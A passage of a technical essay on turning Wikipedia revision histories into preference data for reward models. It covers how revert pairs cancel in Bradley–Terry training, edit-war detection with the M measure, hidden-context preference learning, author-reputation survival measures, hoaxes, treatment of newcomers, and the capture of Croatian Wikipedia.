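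The model's most influential input is whether the editor is registered. In the test data, people reverted unregistered editors about 8 times as often as registered ones. The model flagged them 9.5 times as often, and ORES flagged them 20 times as often. Without information about the editor, the model's ratio fell to about 3, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 84%. A builder who discards every high-risk pair will lose a larger share of the good edits from unregistered editors than from registered ones.

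Whether an edit is reverted also depends partly on whether software flagged it. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* found that an edit's chance of being reverted jumps at the score where Wikipedia's software starts to flag it, and that the jump is larger for registered editors.

### Why the pairs cancel, and how to fix them

Take a good version A. A vandal inserts an insult, which gives V, and a patroller restores A. As in the earlier example of the article about a bridge, stepwise labeling gives "V beats A" and "A beats V", which cancel out. Let d be r(A) − r(V), the lead of the good version over the vandalized one. The total Bradley–Terry penalty for the two pairs is

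log(1 + e^d) + log(1 + e^(−d))

As A's lead grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest, at 2 log 2 (about 1.39), when d = 0, so the model learns nothing about the insult.

The pairs can also do harm in a larger dataset. If other examples have trained the model to score insults lower, so that d is 2, the penalty for these two pairs is 2.25, and training on them pulls d back toward zero.

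If someone fixes a typo on the vandalized page before the patroller arrives, the result is W, which has the correct spelling but still contains the insult. The patroller then restores A, and the labels form a cycle: V beats A, W beats V, and A beats W. The three score differences must add up to zero, so the model can't make them all positive. The penalty is lowest when all three are zero, so A, V and W again get the same score.

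Adding transitive pairs makes this case worse. The new labels "W beats A" and "A beats V" cancel their opposites, leaving only "W beats V" unopposed. The best fit puts W about 0.53 above A and V about 0.53 below it, which gives the page with the insult a 63% chance of beating the clean one.

The repair is to treat the whole detour as one event:

1. Find a version that exactly matches an earlier one, with at least one different version in between.
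2. Drop all the adjacent pairs between the two copies, including the restoring step.
3. Add one pair in which the restored version beats the version it replaced.
4. Carry on from the restored version.

For the history A, V, W, A, B, this leaves the pairs "A beats W" and, if B is an ordinary edit, "B beats A". The first pair uses W because the patroller saw and rejected that version of the page. The repair discards the typo correction, but this loss matters less than removing the contradiction.

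### Where the repair goes wrong

In the TokTrack data, about 8% of fully reverted revisions are self-reverts, in which editors undo their own edits. The editor may have been testing the save button or may have noticed a mistake. Labeling the restored text as better may still be right, but nobody else has judged the edit, so these pairs are worth storing separately.

Other reverts are mistakes that someone later corrects. Suppose B is a good edit to A, a patroller wrongly restores A, and a third person brings B back, so the history is A, B, A, B. Applying the repair to both matches gives "A beats B" and "B beats A", which is the original problem again. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoid it by removing any revert that the next revision reverts, which leaves only "B beats A" here. In the *Baseline* analysis of 2022 data, other active editors had undone about 3–5% of patrollers' vandalism reverts.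 The figure was 8–10% when the count included everyone, even the person whose edit the patroller had removed.

A revert can also stand even though the edit was made in good faith. reframe[Tech] describes how ClueBot NG deleted a new user's note that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in the children's series *Sofia the First*. The note was true, but it was short, full of names and missing the usual wiki formatting. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to penalize short, unformatted additions. Wikimedia's working definition of vandalism might not exclude such edits, because it is based on how experienced the editor is and how quickly the edit was reverted, not on intent. "Undone" is therefore a safer label than "vandalism" unless a person has checked the edit. Some of these reverts are also unfair to the editor, which matters for the survival form of the assumption.

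The repair can't fix damage that nobody noticed. On the English election pages, about 20% of low-quality edits had no recorded revert. Some of these may be model errors, but when Pablo looked at similar edits from the US election, he found that later edits had removed part or all of the text from some of them, and the revert search had missed those removals. The patrolling measurement also found a "noticeable percentage" of unreviewed edits with raised risk scores on German and Polish Wikipedia. On Swedish Wikipedia, 68% of edits from October 2024 were still unreviewed, though most had low scores.

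If the damage stays, "V beats A" remains in the dataset with no opposite pair to cancel it. A builder can look for such pairs by running a revert-risk model over the unreverted edits and having people judge the highest-scoring ones blind, but this will miss some. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and Juneja, 2026), a study of Wikipedia during the 2024 US election, found that editors dealt quickly with high-risk edits, while lower-risk problem content could stay up for long periods. Only about 1% of the hand-coded edits were overt misinformation, and those cases more often involved biased language than factual errors. The blind sample should therefore include some low-scoring edits, and the judges should know the subject well enough to notice a slanted sentence.

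## Edit wars: telling disagreement from repair

Editors remove insults with the same tools they use to remove each other's sincere wording, so a count of reverts mixes repair with disagreement. Among the 40 articles that Sumi and colleagues picked by hand, the one on Benjamin Franklin had about 1,790 reverts, even though its editors worked together peacefully. The article on the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim, had a major edit war but only about 1,130 reverts. Any cutoff low enough to flag the Liancourt Rocks article as an edit war would also flag the Benjamin Franklin article.

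A preference dataset needs to treat the two kinds of revert differently. Labeling the restored text as better works for vandalism but not for an edit war, because each side in an edit war restores the text it prefers.

### How the M measure works

Sumi and colleagues score how disputed an article is with a measure called M, which is based on mutual reverts, where two editors have each undone the other's work on the same page. Most vandals never revert the editor who removed their edit, so counting only mutual reverts discards most of the reverts on a vandalized page like Benjamin Franklin's but few on a disputed one.

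The calculation has four steps:

1. Find all the pairs of editors who have reverted each other on the article.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article.
3. Leave out the pair with the largest weight.
4. Add up the remaining weights and multiply by E, the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

As a formula, with the top pair left out of the sum:

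M = E × Σ min(N of one editor, N of the other)

The second step gives a pair a large weight only if both editors have worked on the article a lot, which reduces the influence of vandals, since they are usually banned before they can make many edits. The third step stops a personal feud between two editors from making the whole article look disputed. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2014) counts each pair once, however often the two revert each other. The 2011 formula could also be read as adding a term for every revert, so anyone who reports M should say which version they used.

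Here is an invented article with three pairs of mutual reverters:

| Pair | Edits to the article | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 200 and 150 | 150 (left out) |
| Ana and Cal | 200 and 40 | 40 |
| Ben and Dee | 150 and 10 | 10 |

Four editors are involved, so M = 4 × (40 + 10) = 200. A vandal who adds one insult and never returns does not change M. If the vandal puts the insult back after Ana removes it, the two become a mutual pair with a weight of only 2, but E rises to 5 and M to 5 × 52 = 260. Most of that increase comes from E, so persistent vandals can still raise M on a page where many people have reverted each other.

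If Ana and Ben were the only two fighting, M would be 0, but their reverts would still fill the history with contradictory pairs. M is therefore useful for choosing which pages to inspect, but the mutual reverts themselves are a better guide to which pairs to remove from a page.

### How well M finds disputed pages

Sumi and colleagues ranked the articles in five language editions by several measures, then checked by hand how many of the top 30 were really disputed.

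| Ranked by | English (of 30) | Hungarian (of 30) | Average, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 27 | 4 | 61% |
| Number of reverts | 29 | 27 | 85% |
| Dispute tags added by editors | 30 | 24 | 89% |
| Mutual reverts | 29 | 28 | 92% |
| M | 28 | 30 | 95% |

M did best on average, but it beat a plain count of mutual reverts by only 5 articles out of 150. In English, it did slightly worse than three of the simpler measures. Its advantage is that it works about equally well in every language tested, while editors in some languages rarely use dispute tags.

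The top 30 are also the easy cases. In random samples of 30 English articles, 8 were disputed at an M of about 50, 18 at about 1,000 and 29 at about 5,600. Researchers often use 1,000 as the cutoff, but two in five articles around that value are not disputed. Nobody knows how many disputed articles M misses, because finding out would take tens of thousands of manual checks.

People agree fairly well about what counts as a dispute. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, asked four judges to look for signs such as accusations, sarcasm and talk of bans. Even the strictest and most lenient judges reached a kappa of 0.79 on 60 pages, about twice the kappa for judges comparing wikiHow sentences. It seems much easier to tell that editors are fighting than to tell whose version is better.

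### How common edit wars are and how they end

Edit wars affect few articles. In English Wikipedia's data from January 2010, Yasseri and colleagues found about 12,000 articles out of 3.2 million with an M above 1,000, and fewer than 100 with an M above a million. These figures are old, but *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (2026), which covers 2021 to early 2025, does not update them because Baker and Al Sawadi chose half of its English articles for being controversial. They again found more reverts on the controversial articles, but fewer in a small Arabic sample.

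Disputed articles can still make up a large part of a dataset, since 27 of the 30 most edited English articles were disputed. Capping the number of pairs per page reduces this problem.

Yasseri and colleagues sorted the articles with an M above 1,000 by how M grew as edits accumulated, and found three patterns:

- **One war, then peace.** M rises quickly and then levels off, as it did for the article on the Danish newspaper cartoons of Muhammad.
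- **Repeated wars.** Quiet periods alternate with new fights, as in the article on Iran. In 44 articles on settled subjects, where outside events were unlikely to restart a fight, wars came about 1,300 edits apart on average.
- **Permanent war.** M keeps rising, as it did for Anarchism and Barack Obama.

Most of the articles fit the first or third pattern, and above an M of about a million only permanent wars remain. The researchers call the first pattern "consensus", but they measured only whether the mutual reverts stopped. That could also happen because an administrator locked the page or banned one side.

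They also read the talk pages, where editors discuss an article, and found that debates were rarely settled on their merits. More often, someone from outside intervened, the editors became exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. This was an impression from reading the discussions rather than a count, but it is a good reason not to assume that the version left after an edit war had the better arguments behind it.

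A few editors also account for most of the conflict. On many articles, the five most active pairs of opponents contributed more than half of M. A hundred reverts on such a page may reflect the preferences of fewer than ten people.

### Different languages fight over different topics

The 2014 chapter by Yasseri and colleagues suggests that a builder who excludes sensitive topics to avoid edit wars would need a different list for each language. They compared the 100 most disputed articles in each of ten editions. Politics, places and religion together made up 57% of them, and articles on Israel, Adolf Hitler, the Holocaust and God were disputed across all three groups of languages.

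Most of the disputed articles were local, though. Of the top 100 in English, 67 were not in the top 100 in German, French or Spanish. The English top ten included a list of professional wrestling employees, half of the Spanish top ten were football clubs, the Czech list included telepathy, and the Hungarian list was mainly about national politics. A topic filter written by someone who reads only English would miss many of these, but you can find mutual reverts without knowing the language.

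### What a reward model learns from the last word

Suppose two groups of editors fight over a sentence. One prefers version A and the other prefers B, and the history is A, B, A, B, A, B. Stepwise labeling gives five adjacent pairs, and B wins three of them while A wins two.

With only two versions, the Bradley–Terry fit matches the share of wins, so it gives B a 60% chance of being preferred. The score gap is log(3/2), or about 0.41. B is ahead only because its supporters made the last edit. If A's supporters had reverted once more, each version would have won three pairs and the fitted probability would be 50%.

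The lead also shrinks as the war gets longer:

| Versions in the history | Wins for B and A | Fitted chance that B is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 67% |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 and 9 | 53% |
| 100 | 50 and 49 | 50.5% |

When the history starts with A, B either ties with A or leads by one win. These numbers don't depend on how many people support each version. One editor defending B against fifty others would produce the same result if the versions alternated in the same way.

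Cleaning can make the problem worse. The rule for mistaken reverts drops any revert that the next revision reverts. Here it removes every revert except the last, leaving only "B beats A". This turns a weak and nearly harmless 60% preference into a confident label for the side that reverted last. The endpoint form gives the same label.

Over many articles, this can teach the model to favor the wording of the more persistent side. If the same two styles of wording compete in 100 edit wars and the more determined side has the last word in 70, the cleaned dataset will show a 70% win rate for that side's style, even if readers are evenly divided.

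### The dispute over "Gaza genocide"

The English Wikipedia article "Gaza genocide" shows that two sides can appeal to the same rule. Editors created it in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" and gave it the shorter title in 2024 after a long discussion. By November 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*, the opening sentence described the genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel.

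On October 28, 2025, an administrator locked the page to everyone but administrators. Five days later, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales objected to the article on its talk page. Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) report in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* that Wales thought the article took sides in a continuing controversy when it should have summarized all the relevant views. Gizmodo quotes his proposed opening, which says that governments, NGOs and legal bodies have "described or rejected" Israel's actions as genocide. The Israeli government rejects the charge and presents its campaign as a legitimate war against Hamas.

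Other editors defended the text. In the exchange reproduced in an unfinished Signpost draft, one replied that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion. Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments and commentators the same weight as UN bodies and human rights scholars. CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group, made a similar argument in an open letter, citing a broad consensus among genocide scholars, human rights organizations and UN experts.

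Both sides say they want a neutral article. Wales wants Wikipedia to attribute a contested claim to the people who make it, while the other side wants the article to follow the weight of expert opinion, even if governments disagree. A blind judge asked which opening is "better" has to choose one of these standards, perhaps without noticing. The article still opens in much the same way a year later, but this doesn't show that the wording is an improvement, because an editor who applies the other standard would still call it worse.

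### What happens when one score has to serve both groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model. In a revision history, this includes which editor made the change and what that editor means by "neutral".

They write the value of text a to a person in context z as u(a, z). The model can learn only a single score for a, so that score has to combine the text's values across contexts. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks texts by their Borda count, the average probability that a text is preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives.

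This can give a surprising ranking. Suppose 60% of editors rank three versions A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Version | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

The model ranks B first, although 60% of the editors prefer A to B. It would rank A first if C were left out of the comparisons, even though nobody prefers C to B. The theorem does not apply exactly to real revision histories, because they don't compare every version with every other one. The problem is harder to predict in these histories, since the editors decide which versions are compared and how often, and an editor who reverts ten times in effect votes ten times.

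A single score also loses how much each group cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college advice chatbot that asks students whether they want information about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying (−1), and the other 20% find it very valuable (+20). The average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favor omitting it, so the reward model learns to omit it.

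More data of the same kind would not fix this. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone when the context is hidden. They also show that merging is safe if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every text, because the model then ranks the texts by their average value. That assumption may be reasonable for small differences in taste about punctuation, but it is a poor one for an edit war, where the same people consistently prefer the same version.

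### Drop the pairs, record the group or predict the disagreement

**Dropping the disputed pairs** is the simplest option, and probably the best one for a model of general writing quality. This only requires removing the stretches of mutual reverts, so spelling corrections and other undisputed edits on the same page can stay. But the resulting model will still score disputed sentences based on whatever it learned elsewhere, so dropping the pairs does not make those scores neutral.

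**Keeping the pairs and recording the group for each** preserves the most information. The score becomes r(y, g), where g is the group, so the model can learn that one group prefers A and the other prefers B. In the six-version example, the two labels for A and the three for B no longer conflict.

The groups are hard to identify because Wikipedia doesn't record them. A builder could infer them from who restores which version, but an editor's side in one dispute may be a poor predictor of their side in the next. Someone must also decide which group's score to use when the model is deployed. For the Gaza article, that would mean choosing between the two standards of neutrality, and that choice can't be derived from the data.

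**Predicting the disagreement** doesn't require the groups to be known. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to output a range of possible scores for each text. In one version, each text gets a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. A large spread means that people are likely to disagree about the text.

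They tested the method on chatbot data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that the labels followed different standards.

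The spread is also useful for choosing outputs. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With another version of the new method, the rate was 32% when the researchers used the average score and 13% when they scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Accuracy on helpfulness with the low-end scores was only two points below the ordinary model's. On a disputed article, scoring this way would favor wording that no large group strongly dislikes, but it could also reward vague sentences or give a small group with extreme views a near-veto.

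A single edit war is not enough to train such a model. A 60% win rate for B could reflect a small difference in means with a small spread or a large difference with a large spread. Distinguishing these cases requires comparisons with other texts. A practical check is to train the model once on pages with few mutual reverts and once on pages with many, using equal numbers of pairs, and compare r². If r² is much lower for the disputed pages, their labels probably mix several standards, which a single score will hide.

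## Text that survives and who can make it survive

After an edit war, the latest version is the one chosen by whoever reverted last, even if few people support it. Labeling text by whether it survives later edits depends less on timing. If a sentence has stayed in an article through 50 later edits, many people have had the chance to remove it and have left it alone, while a sentence added this morning has only its author's approval.

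Surviving repeated review can be strong evidence that a sentence is good, even if each reviewer is careless. Suppose each later editor has a 10% chance of removing a bad sentence and a 1% chance of removing a good one. After 20 editors, 82% of the good sentences remain but only 12% of the bad ones, so survival multiplies the odds that a sentence is good by almost seven. This example assumes that the editors read the sentence, judge it independently and are free to remove it, and any of these conditions can fail on a real wiki.

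### Scoring authors by how long their edits last

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a system that scores authors by whether their work survives, without needing ratings. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their work and lose reputation when later editors undo it. Adler and de Alfaro later developed the system into a tool called WikiTrust.

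Every author starts with a reputation of 0.1. The program goes through the history in order and treats each new revision as a verdict on the ones just before it. Authors gain reputation according to how many of their added words remain in each of the next ten revisions. The program also checks whether their edit moved the page toward or away from each of the next three versions, which gives credit for deleting spam or reordering paragraphs. With d as the edit distance, the score for this check is

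q = [2.2 · d(before, later) − d(after, later)] / d(before, after)

Without the 2.2, q would be the survival measure of Yardım and colleagues on a scale from −1 to 1. If the later version keeps the whole change, q is 2.2. If it restores the old text, q is −1, and the program multiplies negative scores by about 19. A complete rollback therefore subtracts almost nine times as much as keeping the whole change adds. If the later text lies between the old and new versions, q is negative only when less than about 31% of the change remains, so authors usually still gain when others rewrite their work.

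The program then weights each verdict by log(1 + R), where R is the reputation of the later editor. The weight is 10 at the maximum reputation of 22,026 and about 0.095 for a new editor, so a top editor's verdict counts about 105 times as much as a newcomer's. Adler and de Alfaro chose this weighting so that good editors would risk little by undoing a vandal's work. But the weighting also assumes that people whose text has lasted are better judges, and whether they are is part of what a dataset builder needs to find out.

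Adler and de Alfaro tested whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted whether later editors would quickly undo it. On French Wikipedia, leaving out unregistered authors, later editors quickly undid 5.7% of all edits, measured in words, but 23.9% of those by low-reputation authors. Judging authors by their number of past edits worked nearly as well, since later editors quickly undid 21.6% of the edits by authors with low counts. But Adler and de Alfaro argue that an official edit count would be a bad measure, because people would make needless edits to raise it.

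This test shows only that past survival predicts future survival. To check quality, seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. The table covers work that later editors quickly removed.

| Removed work | Author's reputation | Volunteers judged it bad | Volunteers judged it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | Low | 66% | 19% |
| Edits | Higher | 16% | 68% |
| Added text | Low | 74% | 13% |
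| Added text | Higher | 14% | 85% |

Quick removal was a good sign of a bad edit only when its author also had a low reputation. Good edits also disappear, because newer events make them outdated, someone moves the text to another article, or an editor takes down a maintenance notice. A builder who labeled every short-lived edit as bad would be wrong about most of the ones by authors with higher reputations. Adler and de Alfaro do not say whether the volunteers could see who had made each edit. If they could, knowing who the author was may have influenced some of their ratings.

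### Counting the revisions a word outlasts

*A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) uses a simpler measure, word persistence, which is the number of revisions each added word survives. It counts revisions instead of days because a bad word can last for months on a page that nobody edits. To score a whole edit, it averages the logarithms of the counts so that a few long-lasting words do not dominate. For words that last 2, 8 and 32 revisions, this average is 8 when converted back to revisions, while the ordinary average is 14.

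They compared the measure with the quality grades that Wikipedia's volunteers give articles. Over six months, an article whose active editors had a word persistence one standard deviation higher rose by an extra tenth of a grade. The effect is small, although 90% of the articles did not rise at all in that time. The graders are also Wikipedia editors, so they may share the tastes of the people who decide what stays.

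Word persistence is less useful on pages with few editors. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (Yasseri and Kertész, 2012) found that most Wikipedia articles had only a few editors. Among featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors select as its best, the most common number was about 22. A sentence that has survived only its own author's edits has had no independent review, so a builder should count distinct later editors and treat the survival score as missing when there are too few.

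### Hoaxes that lasted

Hoaxes show how well survival indicates that text is true, because they are known to be false. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles about invented people, places and events that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Trusted editors check new articles, which is called patrol. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check and 92% within a day, but about 1% lasted more than a year.

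The longer a hoax had lasted, the more likely it was to stay. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Survival is still evidence that an article is genuine. If nearly all genuine articles survive, getting through the first day multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by about 12, and lasting another year multiplies them by between five and six. So a day of organized checking provides more evidence than the year that follows. Both multipliers are probably too high, because the data leave out hoaxes that nobody has found.

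Text can be widely read without being reviewed. Readers viewed 24 of the hoaxes more than 10,000 times each before anyone flagged them. One article, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years.

People may also fail to recognize a hoax when they look at it. Kumar and colleagues showed participants a hoax next to a genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a classifier. They tended to trust articles with the usual Wikipedia links, boxes and references.

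This formatting also seems to have helped hoaxes survive. Plain text made up 92% of the average hoax that failed patrol, but only 71% of the average successful hoax, which lasted at least a month and had regular readers. The average was 58% for ordinary genuine articles and 81% for genuine ones that editors had wrongly flagged. A reward model trained on survival could therefore learn to reward text for looking like a Wikipedia article. It would have trouble learning to detect hoaxes, because the classifier relied heavily on information outside the text, such as the creator's earlier edits and whether other articles already mentioned the subject.

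### Editors who defend their own words

Some text lasts because its author is still there to defend it. Halfaker and colleagues studied what predicted a revert in a sample of about 1.4 million revisions by registered editors of English Wikipedia, accounting for the editor's experience, the editor's recent record, and the number of words the edit added or removed.

Edits that removed long-lasting words were more likely to lead to a revert. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the persistence of the removed words multiplied the odds of a revert by about 1.18. The researchers see this as evidence that persistence measures quality, since editors would want to protect good text. But the same pattern would appear if editors protected whatever had been there longest, and the researchers note that their result fits earlier evidence of an advantage for whoever writes first.

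Removing the words of active editors had a larger effect. An editor counted as active if they had edited the article or its talk page in the previous two weeks, so the result concerns recent activity rather than seniority. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of active editors who lost words multiplied the odds of a revert by about 1.26. Edits that removed words by the largest number of active editors had about a 50% chance of being reverted. The number of active editors who lost words was the only factor whose effect was equally strong in every subgroup the researchers tried, including experienced editors with good records.

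Halfaker and colleagues conclude that editors inappropriately defend their own contributions. That is a reasonable reading, but active editors are also the most likely to notice a harmful change, and they may know the article best. The effect could therefore come from both attachment to their own words and closer attention to the page. Either way, a sentence will tend to last longer if its writer visits every week than if its writer has left.

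The study also found that experience did not seem to make editors better at avoiding reverts, since the revert rate among people who stayed for at least a year did not noticeably fall over time. New editors as a group had a higher rate because the group included people who were often reverted and soon left. This doesn't rule out a penalty for being new, because looking only at the people who stayed leaves out any newcomers who quit after an unfair revert.

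### Good-faith newcomers

Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied both newcomers who stayed and those who left. Raters read the first session of edits by about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. They separated newcomers who were at least trying to help from those causing damage. On this distinction, 94% of individual ratings matched the group's verdict.

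From 2006 on, the share of newcomers who edited in good faith stayed roughly constant. But the share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% in early 2006 to 18.2% in early 2007. These percentages represent about 5 and 14 people out of roughly 80 in each period, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the rate also rose more generally over the years.

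Because the raters applied one standard to all the years, the increase suggests that Wikipedia had become stricter, not that the newcomers had become worse. Some of these reverts were fair, though, since a well-meaning newcomer can still add a biased or unsourced paragraph. The raters had the impression that most of the rejected newcomers had misunderstood the community's norms.

Newcomers also had little chance of getting their text back. When they objected on the article's talk page, editors who had used Huggle, a program for judging and reverting edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time. Users of Twinkle, which adds similar functions to the normal website, replied 53% of the time. Over the year in which reverts tripled, the share of good-faith newcomers who were still editing after two months, and so could still defend their text, fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

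Revert-risk models learn from decisions like these. The usual fairness check, which Trokhymovych and colleagues applied to their multilingual model, compares how often the model flags edits by unregistered editors with how often people revert those edits. Their model was only slightly harsher than people were. But this check uses human reverts as the standard. If half of the difference between human revert rates for unregistered and registered editors were unfair, a model that copied that difference exactly would still pass.

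The version without information about the editor is more informative. It still flagged unregistered editors more often than registered ones, which suggests that the two groups' edits differ in content. Even this smaller gap may include some bias, because the model was trained on human reverts and may have learned to flag harmless writing habits common among unregistered editors.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

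*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. The administrators reverted edits by people who disagreed and used blocks and bans to stop them from editing.

One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, Croatian Wikipedia called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave denialists' much lower victim counts the same weight as historians'. The wording lasted even though the news outlet Balkan Insight criticized it in 2018.

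The Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment of the case in 2021. Smallbones (2021) reports in *Croatian Wikipedia* that an independent expert wrote it anonymously, presumably to avoid harassment. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of the group as apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The group also used a network of fake accounts to suggest popular support, according to Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*. Several accounts that left a sentence in place may therefore have belonged to one person.

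Adler and de Alfaro's argument that their reputation system would be hard to abuse depends on people being able to restore good work that others undo. An author who undoes good work to hurt a rival risks losing reputation when other people restore it, but the Croatian administrators could block those people. Under the system's rules, the administrators' lasting text would have raised their reputations and given their verdicts more weight, while their opponents would have lost reputation with every revert.

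WikiTrust has another safeguard, which de Alfaro, Pye and Adler describe in *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*. Text gains reputation when several different high-reputation authors have revised it. This makes it harder for one author to inflate the score of their own text, but it would not stop a group of allies who all have high reputations.

The Croatian case appears to be unusual. Serbian Wikipedia is about as old, faced similar threats and largely avoided capture. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people in both communities and concluded that three conditions together made Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable to capture: it was a valuable target, its early bureaucracy was not very open, and its members preferred personal, informal organization to formal rules. A builder could look for these conditions when choosing which wikis to use, though they come from a study of only two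 sites. Comparing articles on sensitive subjects across languages is a more direct check and would have revealed the problem with the Jasenovac article.

Text can also settle on an unrepresentative view without anyone abusing their power. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (Iñiguez, Török and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation in which each editor, and the article itself, has an opinion between 0 and 1. Editors change the article if it is too far from their own view, but move toward its view if it is already close. With medium-sized edits and a fixed group of editors, the article swings back and forth until everyone agrees, often on a position nearer one of the extremes than the original mainstream view. The simulation shows that editors may have no objections partly because the text has changed their views, though it doesn't show how often this happens with real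 articles.

### Quality, power and attention

A simple formula brings these causes together:

log-odds of survival = a × quality + b × power + c × attention

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Power is an author's ability to defend an edit, including through status, allies and administrator rights. Attention is how closely other people check the edit, so c is usually negative. The formula is a simplification, since close attention should hurt bad edits more than good ones.

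Suppose 95% of insiders' edits survive but 80% of newcomers' edits do. The log-odds of survival are 2.94 and 1.39, a gap of about 1.56. If both groups' edits receive the same attention, differences in quality and power must account for the whole gap, but we can't tell from the revision history how much comes from each.

| Explanation | Gap due to quality | Gap due to power | Newcomers' survival if they had insiders' power |
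|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.56 | 0 | 80% |
| Equal parts | 0.78 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Power only | 0 | 1.56 | 95% |
| Newcomers' edits are better | −0.50 | 2.06 | 97% |

All four explanations fit the survival rates equally well. Collecting ten times as many edits would measure the gap of 1.56 more precisely but would not help us choose between the explanations. If patrollers also check newcomers more closely, even more combinations are possible.

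Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent's behavior into a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which is how it turns those wants into actions. Different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. For example, an agent that always makes the best choice for one reward acts just like one that always makes the worst choice for the opposite reward.

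Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some clearly wrong combinations of reward and planner are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. Some assumption about the planner, meaning how the agent chooses, has to come from outside the observations. In a revision history, the reward corresponds to what the community considers good writing, and the planner to the process of reviewing and reverting. A builder who treats all surviving text as preferred assumes that this process works perfectly.

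### Evidence that can separate them

Outside ratings are the most direct help. Blind judges can rate a sample of edits from both groups, and the builder can then compare survival among edits with the same rating. Here is an invented example that produces the same survival rates as before:

| | Insiders | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that judges rate as good | 95% | 85% |
| Survival of good edits | 97% | 88% |
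| Survival of bad edits | 57% | 35% |
| Overall survival | 95% | 80% |

If newcomers' good and bad edits survived at the insiders' rates, their overall survival would be 0.85 × 97% + 0.15 × 57% = 91%. So 11 points of the 15-point gap come from how the community treats the edits, and the other 4 come from the difference in ratings. The 11 points may include differences in attention and differences in quality that a good-or-bad rating misses. The judges should also come from outside the community, because ratings by Croatian Wikipedia's administrators would have confirmed their own decisions.

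Another useful source is reviews in which the reviewer did not know who wrote the text. Wikipedia's ordinary history has few of these because it shows a name beside every edit. The switch to temporary accounts did not change this, since reviewers can still see that an editor is logged out. A wiki could create such reviews by hiding names from patrollers for a random sample of edits. If the gap between newcomers and insiders shrank in that sample, the reduction would measure how much names had affected the reviews. It would not measure the advantage authors gain later by returning to defend their text.

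Rule changes that affect power or attention but not quality can separate the causes. Wikipedia's risk flags are an example: two edits just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally risky, but only one is flagged. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, by TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, uses this cutoff to measure the flag's effect. Reverts jumped more for registered editors than for unregistered ones, which suggests that reviewers had been relying on signs such as a missing account and overlooking bad edits by established editors. Other editors were also less likely to undo the reverts of flagged edits. Comparing edits near the cutoff gives an estimate of the effect of attention on those edits, but not of the effect of power.

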